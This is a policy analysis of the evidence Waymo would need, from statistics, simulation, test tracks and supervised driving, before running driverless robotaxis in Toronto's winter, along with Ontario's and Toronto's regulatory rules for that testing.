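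Waymo could test its simulator by using it before a storm to predict, for example, how often the cars will slip by more than half a metre on a given set of streets, then comparing the prediction with what happens. A simulator that makes accurate predictions for several storms deserves more trust than one that engineers have adjusted to match past storms.

Test tracks have surfaces of known grip and no pedestrians. Waymo says it pushes its cars to their limits there, and its winter post includes a picture of one in a snow chamber. The 3/n rule works for repeated trials too. Sixty stops on ice without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 5%, and it takes 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even then, the result applies to the street only if the track resembles it, and a smooth sheet of ice has no ruts, streetcar rails or patches of bare asphalt under one wheel.

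Snowy driving in other cities could add far more distance. If Waymo had 1.2 million collision-free snowy miles from Detroit, Minneapolis and elsewhere, adding them to Toronto's 400,000 would reduce the upper limit from 7.5 collisions per million miles to 1.9. That assumes a snowy mile is equally risky everywhere. An analyst who gave the outside miles half weight would count them as 600,000, which would put the limit at 3 collisions per million miles.

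Waymo's usual method for a new city relies on this kind of transfer. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready*, the company compares the car's driving with a "proven baseline", looks for local differences, adjusts the software where needed and validates it again. Waymo says it finds fewer local differences with every city. For Miami, the baseline was years of driverless service in other warm places. Waymo has no such baseline for snow, because its driverless service in Denver opened to the public only this September.

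Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo should collect four seasons of data in the US Northeast before it carries paying riders there. By that standard, Waymo would need at least a full year of supervised driving in Toronto, and a mild winter might not be much of a test.

Some evidence can only come from driving without a specialist in the car. In its August post, Waymo argued that there is no substitute for driverless experience, because people and simulations can "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations. For example, a specialist might brush slush off a lens at a coffee stop without thinking to report it. The test should therefore include the first driverless runs in snow, with few cars and no passengers.

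### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo combines its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" in a stated use. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) divides hazards into three categories. Architectural hazards come from the car and its equipment, such as a sensor heater that fails. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as braking too late on ice. In-service operational hazards come from running the fleet and would include a tow truck that can't reach a stranded taxi.

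Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria to decide whether to release a particular version. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains the criteria, and Waymo's safety post of 24 September 2026 links to it. The next table lists the five criteria most relevant to winter. The right-hand column is an inference about what snow would require.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What snow would require |
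|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car avoids crashes that others start, against a benchmark such as a model of an attentive driver | The same model driver on an equally slippery road |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers | Human crash rates on snowy roads |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, and cars that staff have to retrieve | Targets for streets narrowed by snow |
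| High-severity assessment | Coverage of situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones appear | Enough storms for new situations to become rare |
| Field safety | Monitoring after launch, with the option of suspending service | Limits for stopping before and during a storm |

The attentive driver in the first row is a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. Waymo has used this model since at least *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The second criterion is closest to the mileage calculation above. It combines real collisions with simulated ones and near misses, which are much more common than crashes and so provide useful numbers sooner.

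The fourth row, how much remains unknown, can be estimated roughly with statistics. Suppose specialists take control 200 times in snow and engineers sort the causes into types. If 30 types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next takeover will be of a new type is about 30 in 200, or 15%. Waymo could plot this estimate after every storm. If it was still 15% in March, the pilot would probably have found most of the common problems, but about one takeover in seven would still have a new type of cause.

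At Waymo, the people responsible for each method recommend targets and report the results, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the software release. The board can limit a release by excluding some conditions, starting with part of the fleet, or capping the distance the cars may drive.

A cap on snowy miles could be useful in the first driverless winter. If a rate as high as 7.5 serious collisions per million miles is still plausible after the pilot, limiting the fleet to 20,000 snowy miles would keep the expected number to 0.15 at most. The cap would limit total harm, but it would not reduce the risk to someone crossing in front of one of the cars.

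Favarò and colleagues say little about weather in the criteria paper. They mention denser fog as a condition that Waymo might gradually add to the operational design domain, and point out that rainfall can differ between two cities even if the domain includes the same range of rain for both. They don't discuss snow, but *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) commits the company to going through its readiness process before it deploys under new operating conditions, which would include snow.

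The paper also contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. Waymo isn't unusual in this. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no single criterion for deciding when a system has been tested enough. Its participants combined requirements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, and one stressed how hard it was to say how much road data is needed to show that a system is mature.

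### What the outside audits checked

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case program. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff, and found that the program followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and an international standard, ISO 15026-2. They also spent several days observing remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice.

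These audits are reasonable evidence that Waymo has a sound method and uses it. They don't establish that a particular conclusion is right, and Waymo's announcement doesn't mention weather. The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, goes further in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), which would have regulators check that the service itself has passed a safety case audit and that the company has adequately documented its operational design domain. In Toronto, auditors would have to examine the argument for driving in snow, including the snowfall and road conditions at which service stops.

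The auditors' independence matters too. Koopman's *Independence and Safety* explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires reviewers to disclose possible conflicts of interest and to have had no part in the engineering. Waymo did not say in its announcement whether the audits met that standard.

San Francisco's power failure came a month after the announcement. Waymo told California regulators that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. on 20 December. Its remote assistance had passed an audit but could not keep up with the requests.

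A pilot with specialists aboard could miss the same weakness, because a person at the wheel can drive on. Waymo could test for it in Toronto by having specialists wait, where it is safe, while the car requests help from remote staff during a storm. With only a few cars in the city, Waymo would have to add simulated requests to create a realistic surge in demand.

### Koopman's objections and Waymo's answers

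Koopman (2024) urged companies to state their release criteria in advance and track the results. Waymo has published its criteria and says it sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. But it keeps the numbers private, so an outsider can't tell whether the software met the original targets or Waymo changed them to suit the software. Waymo could settle this for Toronto by publishing its snow targets before the winter of 2027–28.

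Koopman also argues that being better than human drivers overall is only a starting point, and that companies should avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people. In winter, a taxi might have far fewer collisions with other cars yet hit more pedestrians who step out from behind snowbanks. Favarò and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by arguing that a company doesn't have to choose between assessing overall statistics and assessing individual behaviour. Waymo assesses pedestrians and cyclists under a separate criterion, and a single event has blocked a release in the past. This is a good answer in principle, but the pilot would have to produce enough encounters with pedestrians in snow for Waymo to apply this approach.

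Waymo compares each software update's predicted collisions with those of earlier versions and monitors the fleet after release. These checks should catch a fault in a situation that the company already tests. They would be less reliable for a fault that appears only on ice if the update is released in September and the first ice forms in December. Waymo could reduce the risk by running every stored winter scenario before each release, even in summer, and by limiting changes once the snow season starts.

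### Which generation the Toronto cars carry

Waymo's winter claims are about its sixth-generation system, but its first Toronto cars are almost certainly fifth-generation. Vorano identified them as Jaguar I-Paces, and both Electrek and *Waymo begins fully autonomous ops with 6th-gen Driver* link that model to the fifth-generation system. When Waymo announced driverless operation with the new system, it named the Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5 as vehicles for it. Waymo's Toronto page shows a Jaguar but doesn't specify which system the local cars have.

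Waymo justifies using data from the older cars by saying that its software learns from the whole fleet. In 2024, it said that experience from earlier hardware "drastically reduces" the miles needed to train and validate the new system. This is plausible for some kinds of evidence but not others. The ratings below are judgements.

| Evidence from the Jaguars | Value for sixth-generation cars |
|---|---|
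| Street maps and the position of snowbanks | High, because the streets are the same |
| How drivers and pedestrians behave in snow | High |
| Road grip | Moderate, because tires and vehicle weight may differ |
| Camera images and lidar scans for training | Moderate, because the sensors and their positions differ |
| Takeovers after a poor driving decision | Moderate, if Waymo replays them with the new software |
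| Takeovers after slush blocks a sensor | Low |
| Stopping distance, and range in the cold | Low, because the vehicle is different |

Favarò and colleagues define a release in Waymo's approval process as specific hardware and software in a specific vehicle. They say that a new set of sensors or a new base vehicle may require extra reviews. Data from earlier versions can still count where it remains relevant. In November 2025, California's motor vehicle department gave Waymo the approval it needed to deploy the Ojai there.

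The change to sixth-generation cars could leave Waymo with one less winter of evidence from Toronto. If the first of these cars arrive in the autumn of 2027, they will have one full winter there before the end of 2028. Bringing in even ten this January would let Waymo see early how well their heaters and cleaners work in Toronto slush, and give it time to fix what fails before the following winter.

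### Evidence to ask for in each condition

The table below is inferred from the research and calculations above, and neither Waymo nor a regulator has adopted it. It assumes that Waymo collects the road evidence with the same vehicle, sensors and main software version that will carry riders, and reports results for pedestrians separately.

| Condition | From supervised driving in Toronto | From simulation, test tracks or other cities | Reason to keep the specialist |
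|---|---|---|---|
| Falling snow | Replayed takeovers by snowfall rate, over at least ten separate storms; time with two or more types of sensor blocked | The same storms in simulation, with the sensor losses measured on the road | The car detects pedestrians too late to stop, or doesn't know that a sensor is blocked |
| Packed snow | Planned and actual stopping distances; meetings with oncoming cars on one-lane streets | Detroit and Minneapolis drives with the same software | The car often slides past stop lines or needs a person to get it out of a narrow street |
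| Ice | How often the software labels ice as normal road, and its speed when it does | About 3,000 test-track stops on surfaces of known grip, including ice under one side of the car | Specialists regularly slow the car before it detects the ice |
| Deep cold | Sensors, doors, charging and range after hours parked outside | Cold-chamber tests and Minneapolis drives, because Toronto has only two or three days a year below −20 °C | Equipment fails during a trip, or the car can't keep a stranded passenger warm |
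| Thaw | Sensor visibility in salt spray; slips on meltwater that refreezes after sunset | Detroit and Washington drives near 0 °C | Covers stay dirty until someone wipes them, or the car treats refrozen water as wet road |

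## What Ontario requires before the driver can leave

Waymo needs approval from Ontario's Ministry of Transportation before it can test in Toronto with nobody in the driver's seat. The city can comment on an application but can't block it. Waymo would have to declare that its cars are safe and describe their limits, but the province's published rules don't require a test in snow. The regulation that governs the testing program ends in October 2027, so the province will have to extend or replace it before a 2028 service can open.

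### Testing with a person at the wheel

Ontario's *O. Reg. 306/15*, a regulation under the Highway Traffic Act, bans most automated vehicles from public roads unless the province has approved their owner to test them. The owner must also have built the vehicles as automated vehicles or converted them. Waymo adds its own sensors and software to Jaguars, so it would qualify as a converter. Element Fleet Management can maintain the cars but couldn't hold the approval in Waymo's place.

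The Registrar of Motor Vehicles, a provincial official, decides on applications. The Registrar can ask for any relevant information, require a company to demonstrate that a vehicle can drive safely in Ontario, and attach any condition to an approval. If a company breaks a condition, or the Registrar believes the testing won't be safe, the approval can be revoked on the day the company receives notice. The Registrar could require a winter demonstration but doesn't have to, because the regulation doesn't mention weather.

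Waymo's autonomous specialists must stay in the driver's seat and monitor the car. Ontario treats the person in that seat as the driver even while the software is driving, so a specialist could in principle be charged if the car slid through a stop sign. Waymo must also carry at least $5 million in liability insurance for each car.

A company has 10 days to report a collision, including its location, its apparent cause and any injuries or damage. Ontario is stricter with heavy automated trucks, which have had their own pilot since 2025. Their operators must report a collision within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *Ontario introduces pilot project for automated commercial motor vehicles*. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 161/25* also requires $10 million of insurance.

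Companies also fill in a yearly form and meet ministry staff twice a year to discuss progress. The Government of Ontario's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* page lists testing speeds, road types, collisions and disengagements among the details the form covers, but not weather or road surface. A company might therefore report 40 disengagements without revealing that 35 of them happened on snow.

The switch to sixth-generation cars may get little scrutiny. Under the regulation, a company has 10 days to notify the Registrar of a new model it is testing. The ministry asks for a new application when a company changes its testing plan, but the ministry would have to decide that new sensors, heaters and cleaners count as a change to the plan.

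### Testing with an empty driver's seat

Ontario has allowed driverless testing since 2019. To begin it, Waymo must submit a new application and meet additional conditions, including these:

1. Declare that the technology is safe and effective, based on previous testing. The ministry may ask for proof.
2. Accept full liability.
3. Describe the environment and limits the car is designed for, which amounts to its operational design domain.
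4. Be able to monitor the car and control it if required.
5. Be able to bring the car to a safe stop, and explain how.
6. Give police, the city and other affected authorities a plan for how the car will behave around emergency crews and construction zones.
7. Tell the city where the testing will happen, and get the ministry's approval in advance for provincial highways, which in Toronto include the 401.
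8. Put signs on the car that identify it as a driverless vehicle under test.

The first condition relies mainly on the company's own judgement, and the ministry has not published a numerical threshold for the evidence. In a 2025 slide presentation, Jerome Brideau, a team leader in the ministry's road safety office, asked the audience whether automated vehicles should have to be as safe as human drivers, significantly safer or nearly perfect. For snow, the answer also depends on which human drivers the ministry compares the vehicles with, since many drive too fast on ice.

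The third condition is the most useful for winter, and Magna's short-lived delivery pilot shows how a company might meet it. The City of Toronto's *Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto Under the Highway Traffic Act* (2025), a staff report, lists the limits Magna set for its three-wheeled vehicles, which had a top speed of 32 km/h. They could operate in light snow, but Magna would pause them in moderate or heavy snowfall, or when snow hid all the road markings. Human supervisors would take control on hills in snowy or icy conditions.

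With limits like these, Waymo could apply for driverless testing without evidence from snow-covered streets, because its cars wouldn't drive on them. The published conditions include no standard for widening the limits later.

The fourth condition could cause disagreement over what counts as control. Magna's remote operator could drive the vehicle, and a supervisor followed in a second car. Waymo's remote staff mainly respond to queries from the car, so the ministry will have to decide whether that counts. The difference matters when a taxi is stuck in a rut and someone needs to rock it back and forth.

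Neither the regulation nor the program page rules out driverless testing in bad weather. Any such limit would have to come from the application form or the Registrar's conditions for Waymo.

### Why a 2028 service needs a new regulation

The regulation was due to end on 31 December 2025. A month before that, Ontario filed *O. Reg. 268/25* (2025), which moved the end date to 13 October 2027. That was still the end date on 17 October 2026, the day after Waymo announced its plans, according to EconoTimes' *Ontario Clears Waymo for Toronto Robotaxi Testing Ahead of 2028 Goal* (2026).

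The new date falls just before the winter of 2027–28, which is likely to be Waymo's most important test season in Toronto. If the province is late in extending the regulation, Waymo could lose part or all of that winter. If the regulation lapsed, the ban on automated vehicles would end, but so would the exemptions that driverless cars depend on, including one from a stunt-driving rule against driving while out of the driver's seat. Waymo's legal position would then be uncertain.

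The regulation may also rule out paid rides, because it permits automated vehicles "only for testing purposes", but it doesn't define testing or mention fares. Gatik carried groceries for Loblaw under the program and Magna delivered packages to customers, so the ministry has accepted some commercial work as testing. It might accept a limited number of paid rides on the same basis.

The Ontario Ministry of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles Pilot Project* (2021) describes the pilot as a way to evaluate the vehicles' safety before they become widely available to the public. A permanent taxi service open to everyone is much harder to describe as a test. Any Waymo service in 2028 needs a new end date for the pilot, and a full commercial service almost certainly needs new legal wording as well.

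The provincial cabinet could make some of these changes without a vote in the legislature. Section 228 of the Highway Traffic Act, according to a copy posted on UrbanToronto, lets cabinet set up projects by regulation for research, testing or evaluation. Cabinet could use that power to extend the pilot and perhaps to include paid rides. But a permanent service would not fit well under a power meant for tests, so it may require an amendment to the Act.

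The province can act quickly. It proposed the last extension in October 2025 and filed it on 27 November. But in September 2021 the ministry proposed amendments that would have expanded the pilot, among other things, and it did not drop them until August 2025.

### What the city and Transport Canada control

Toronto can't opt out of the pilot or refuse a company that the province has approved, according to the same City of Toronto report. For driverless testing, the city is entitled to written notice and a copy of the plan for work zones and emergency crews. The city's *Testing Automated Vehicles in Toronto* page notes that Toronto has no by-laws specifically on automated vehicles and that its guidelines for the plan are voluntary.

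The city has more influence over the streets, since it decides which ones to plough first and where to ban parking during a storm. *Planning for Curbside Management when Autonomous Vehicles Arrive* (Saxe, 2026), a city council motion from July 2026, proposed that staff start work on a kerb strategy covering automated vehicles, with a progress update in 2027. To be useful in Toronto, the strategy would have to allow for snowbanks.

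Toronto also licenses ride-hailing companies. According to McGrath's analysis for the Ontario broadcaster TVO, *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Can the city learn from past mistakes?* (2026), the city could use that power to limit the number of driverless cars downtown at busy times or to charge for them. The city might try to use the same power to keep driverless taxis off streetcar routes during a declared storm.

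The province could override such a rule, as it has overridden the city on bike lanes and speed enforcement. The province is also planning a ride-hailing pilot outside Toronto. The Association of Municipalities of Ontario (2026) noted in a letter to the transportation minister that the pilot is meant to inform possible province-wide regulation. Such regulation could weaken the city's licensing power before Waymo's service starts.

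Transport Canada regulates the vehicle. Cars built in Canada or imported must meet federal safety standards or get an exemption, which would matter most for a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Magna imported its vehicles on temporary permits that let each one stay up to a year. Transport Canada also publishes guidelines for testing automated vehicles, which Ontario encourages companies to use as a starting point, according to Mondaq's *Exploring regulatory pathways toward the safe adoption of autonomous vehicles*. But the province decides whether a company can test on Toronto's streets, and in what weather.

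### The dispute over approval

The Ontario government broadly supports automated vehicles, and McGrath links that support to jobs in the province's car industry. He thinks the main political threat to Waymo will come from motorists who get stuck behind its cautious cars and complain to the premier. Streets narrowed by snow could make this worse.

BNN Bloomberg reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was committed to safer streets and more accessible mobility. The same story mentioned sceptics' doubts about whether the cars can handle bad weather, which that commitment doesn't answer. *Waymo to begin robotaxi pilot in Toronto* (Nichols, 2026) cites a Toronto Star report that by December 2025 Waymo had been lobbying city hall on by-laws and regulations.

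City politicians have been less welcoming. CTV News' *Could self-driving rideshare vehicles be coming to Toronto?* reported that the mayor's office was pushing back against driverless taxis when news emerged that Waymo wanted to come. In June 2025, city council told staff to inform the premier and the transportation minister that it objected to Magna's pilot. Neither office replied, according to the City of Toronto's *Correspondence Update on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Program* (2025). McGrath noted that Waymo's arrival had not been debated during this autumn's city election campaign, so voters learned little about what a new council would do.

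Technologists for Democracy, a group of tech workers and advocates, published an open letter against Waymo in the spring, citing privacy, control of data, lost work and congestion. On the day of the announcement, the group urged governments to pause the rollout and consult residents. The Toronto chapter of Build Canada, which wants the city to adopt self-driving cars early, welcomed Waymo. The industry group Chamber of Progress said Waymo could create jobs.

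Zeeshan Qadri, who heads the Canadian branch of an industry association for uncrewed vehicles, told Vorano that Waymo's record shows it reduced the accident rate in every city where it launched. Waymo's own analysis supports a narrower claim, because it doesn't measure whether a city's overall accident rate fell.

Winter has played only a small part in this argument. A pause to consult residents would address privacy and congestion, but Waymo would gather evidence about driving in snow only if it kept testing with specialists during the pause.

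### Whether the rules would reveal a winter weakness

Magna's pilot shows how little the city might learn. Magna put its vehicles on the road on 26 May 2025 and ended the pilot that fall, so they never drove through a Toronto winter. Councillors debated the pilot in May without seeing the province's permit rules, according to The Trillium's *Councillors raise concerns about province's self-driving vehicle pilot*. The City of Toronto's *Supplementary Report on the Automated Vehicle Pilot Deployment in Toronto* (2025) explains that staff later gave them the approval documents as confidential attachments because the ministry had asked for secrecy.

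According to Global News, the city heard about problems partly through unsolicited reports from the public. One was that a vehicle did not turn right at red lights. The province collects yearly reports from companies but doesn't share them with municipalities.

Suppose a driverless Waymo gets stuck on a streetcar track for half an hour in January. If it hasn't hit anything, Waymo doesn't have to file a collision report within 10 days. Waymo might count the event as a disengagement on its yearly form, and the ministry could then learn of it months later. The transit agency would know that a taxi had blocked its streetcars, but not how often this had happened across the city.

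City staff asked the province to fix many of these gaps in *Comments from the City of Toronto (COT) on the Proposed Extension* (Curtis, 2024), a letter to the ministry from the acting head of the city's transportation department. The letter is dated 2024, but the city clerk lists it as October 2025, which must be right because it discusses the Magna pilot. In past Toronto pilots, vehicles stopped abruptly and had trouble taking turns at stop signs, and one shut down in a live lane and couldn't move aside.

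Curtis recommended that companies report takeovers per 1,000 km, near misses and the causes of system failures, and share data with cities. The province would publish a list of approved pilots with their operating limits, distance driven and incidents, and strictly limit the size of each fleet until the vehicles had shown they could obey all the basic rules of the road. Curtis also asked that the law specify whom police should charge when a driverless car is at fault.

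These would be improvements, but the letter doesn't mention snow. The amendment Ontario filed five weeks later changed only the end date, so none of the recommendations became part of the regulation. The ministry could still adopt some of them through its application form or a company's approval.

The regulation also required the minister to complete an evaluation of the pilot before 1 January 2026, but not to publish it. It doesn't require an outside examiner to check a company's safety declaration, though the Registrar could ask for an independent audit.

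California makes more information public than Ontario. Its motor vehicle department has posted collision reports online, along with companies' takeover figures. The state also requires separate permission for testing and deployment, and a second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, approves passenger service. Ontario's pilot has no equivalent to the commission's approval. Outsiders can use California's records to check some of a company's claims, although the records would reveal little about driving in snow.

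Without a new law, Ontario could get better evidence about winter driving than California has. As a condition of driverless testing, the Registrar could require Waymo to state its snow limits, break down takeovers by road surface, and report every car that blocks a street or streetcar track. The Registrar could also ask for a demonstration on packed snow and ice with the same sensors and software that Waymo plans to use without a driver. If Waymo also had to publish the results, the city could compare them with its own records of ploughing and blocked streets.
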